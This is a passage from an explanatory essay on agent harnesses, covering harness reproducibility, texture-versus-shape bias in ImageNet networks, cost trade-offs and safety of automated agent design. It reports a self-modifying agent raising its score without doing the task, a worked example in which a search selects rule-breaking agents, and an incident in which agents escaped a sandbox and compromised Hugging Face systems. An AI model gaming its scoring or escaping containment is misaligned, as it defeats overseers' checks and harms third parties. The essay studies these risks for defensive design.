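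People also can't work out how a model will respond to the prompts in a harness just by reading them. They need to know which code was running too, because harnesses change between releases and between runs, and even during a run if the agent edits its own tools, as Floridi (2026) notes in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*. Since different configurations can change one model's score several-fold, Floridi proposes a versioned record of which model ran in which harness.

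So the claim by Hu and colleagues holds for rules that the code enforces, such as the ban on repeated messages. It is much weaker for instructions that the model may not follow. Code is still easier to check than behaviour learned in training. When o3 tests its own programs, people can read the tests, but no line of code determines when it writes them. Developers have to run it on many problems to find out when it does, and they have to retrain it or give it new instructions to change that behaviour.

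### Texture and shape

Training finds whatever raises the score, which may not be what the designers intended. Pictures of network features, such as those by Zeiler and Fergus, often highlighted parts of objects, and many researchers concluded that networks recognise objects by their shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

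| Who classified the images | Chose the shape, % | Chose the texture, % |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

Networks could score well on ImageNet by relying on texture. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show the outline of most objects, had the right label among its five best guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50.

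Geirhos and colleagues then changed the training data but kept the architecture. They repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. After training on these images, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time, but its top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image, then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones, raised accuracy to 76.7% and raised the network's object detection score on PASCAL from 70.7 to 75.1.

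Later researchers have questioned the test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often could not agree on which texture an image contained. They also objected to reporting only the ratio of shape answers to texture answers, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same ratio as one that recognises 80% and 20%. On the clearer images they made, convolutional networks recognised 46% of shapes and 63% of textures, so texture still led, but by less than in the original test. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) identified another flaw. Removing the misleading texture from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images had.

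Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour separately instead of putting them in conflict. They concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape (small details of form), and that modern training methods and architectures such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers reduce this dependence considerably. Models for medical images depended more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still found that standard networks mostly followed texture when it conflicted with shape, while networks trained with the help of language relied more on shape.

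These studies differ on how strong the preference for texture is, and the original percentages probably overstate it. The networks learned it from the photographs and labels, and none of the studies gives evidence that the designers chose it. Researchers needed specially altered images to discover it.

### When agents fit the test

A learned objective can have the same problem. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons at the start of training, so the reward model was not trained on the agent's later behaviour. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training lets people correct such behaviour when it appears.

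Harness searches can fit their tests too closely. *RRSI* (Chen-Yu Lee, 2026) describes a search that guards against this by limiting how many changes each new version may combine, rejecting changes that look specific to the benchmark, and deleting those that help too little. Even so, it gained up to 14.1 points on the kind of tasks used for the search but at most 4.7 points on five other benchmarks.

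Held-out tasks are a fair test of a harness only if the search never uses them. *Self-Harness* reports large gains on held-out terminal tasks for three models, including a rise from 40.5% to 61.9% for MiniMax M2.5. But according to Weng's description, the system accepted a change only if it also did no harm on those tasks. They therefore helped to select the harness, so the reported gains probably overstate how much it would improve performance on new tasks.

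An agent can also exploit its scoring, and at least one self-modifying agent has raised its score without doing the task. Weng expects such problems wherever a program optimises itself against a signal, whether from software tests, a benchmark or another model acting as judge. She advises keeping the evaluator and the permissions outside what the search can edit, and adding held-out tests, checks of the agent's records and human review of important decisions.

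### Whether to invest in a harness

Developers disagree about how much work to put into code that a better model may make unnecessary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) argues that a harness contains assumptions about what the model cannot do by itself, and that these become outdated as models improve. Anthropic therefore built its service for running agents around interfaces that can stay the same while developers change or delete the harness code behind them. McAteer expects the remaining harness to serve mainly the people using it, by managing what needs their attention. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* found that many harness adjustments that helped one model did nothing for another, and that some made newer versions worse, which is a reason to be cautious about fine-tuning harnesses.

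The opposite view is that a good harness is worth building now. *Agent Harness Engineering*, a post on Addy Osmani's blog, argues that a decent model in a great harness beats a great model in a bad one. This claim rests on the writer's own experience, but *Harness-of-Harness* (Shuyue Hu, 2026) reports measurements. Its system runs existing programming agents in repeated rounds of planning, coding and testing, and specifies outputs that a program can check instead of prescribing the steps. After three rounds, the agents scored on average 52% higher, in relative terms, than in their usual harnesses. Some of this gain may come from the extra rounds, since trying again also helps.

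The best evidence for investing comes from cheaper models. Yang and colleagues tested three small models on seven routine business tasks and had a program adapt the harness to each combination. Performance improved significantly in 16 of the 21 combinations, and in seven of them the small model caught up with a large one. In one task, an agent had to process departments' equipment requests and keep each department within its budget:

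| Model and harness | Accuracy, % | Cost relative to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, general harness | 97.3 | 100% ($0.22 per request) |
| Gemma 4 26B, general harness | 75.0 | Not stated |
| Gemma 4 26B, adapted harness | 98.3 | 8% |

The adapted harness gave the small model a fixed plan, fewer tools and the rule against repeated messages. This worked because every request called for roughly the same steps. In general, harnesses helped more when the tasks varied less, and they helped the more capable of the small models most. Yang and colleagues found that the largest models often did well in a general harness, which is consistent with developers deleting code written for those models.

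The choice then depends partly on how soon the savings cover the cost of adapting and testing a harness for the small model. The small model costs 8% of the larger model's $0.22 per request, a saving of about 20 cents. If the harness work costs $5,000, a company with 1,000 requests a day recovers this in less than a month, well before a new model is likely to make the harness obsolete. A company with 1,000 requests a month would need about two years, and should probably use a general harness with a larger model.

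Weng's forecast combines both positions. She thinks models may eventually absorb many improvements to harnesses, but that connections to outside tools and information will remain. She compares this to prompt engineering, where tricks of wording became less important as models improved, but people still had to specify goals, constraints, context and ways to evaluate the result.

### Safety arguments for and against automated design

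Hu and colleagues acknowledged that code written by a model could do damage, even without harmful intent, because of the model's limited ability or poor alignment with what people want. They ran all generated code in isolated environments, inspected it by hand and put warnings in the published program. They also acknowledged that automating agent design might speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which many researchers consider dangerous.

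They published anyway, for two main reasons. Anyone with paid access to a language model could build such a search without expensive hardware, and they thought it better for other researchers to know this. They also expected automatic design to produce explicit workflows that people could audit. The second reason depends on people being able to read and check the code, which becomes less realistic as searches produce more and longer programs.

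Other researchers think that automated design has neglected safety. Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRAS*, write that most work treats robustness as an afterthought, which leaves agents open to attacks and to their own failures. Their system includes robustness in the score that guides the search:

reward = α × correctness + ρ × resistance to attacks + η × internal reliability − β × cost

The score for resistance to attacks starts at 1 and shrinks by a fixed proportion with each violation a monitoring program detects. The resulting agents performed best both with and without attacks, and attacks lowered their performance the least.

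A search can trade away any term in a score for gains in another. Suppose that correctness counts for 1, resistance to attacks counts for 0.5, and each rule violation multiplies the resistance score by 0.8. Leaving out the other terms, a correct answer with two violations earns 1 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 1.32, while a wrong answer with none earns 0.5, so the search will select the agent that breaks the rules. A permission that the agent cannot change prevents this trade by making the forbidden action unavailable, however much it would raise the score.

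For the same reason, developers should not test limits on an agent the way they test aids to its ability. If they remove a planning step and the agent does just as well, they can leave it out. If they remove a rule against deleting customers' files, the agent may also do just as well, or better, but the rule was there to prevent rare, damaging actions that the benchmark may never provoke. Freehand's high scores, for example, did not show that its users could do without a sandbox.

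Vaykhansky and Shaket (2026), in *Agent harness engineering*, an article for the software company Red Hat, make the same distinction. They expect abilities to move into the model, but want the surrounding infrastructure to enforce permissions, sandboxes and policies. They cite an incident in July 2026 in which agents under evaluation at a leading AI laboratory escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and compromised some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A more capable model needs fewer instructions on how to work, but it is also better at getting around weak barriers.
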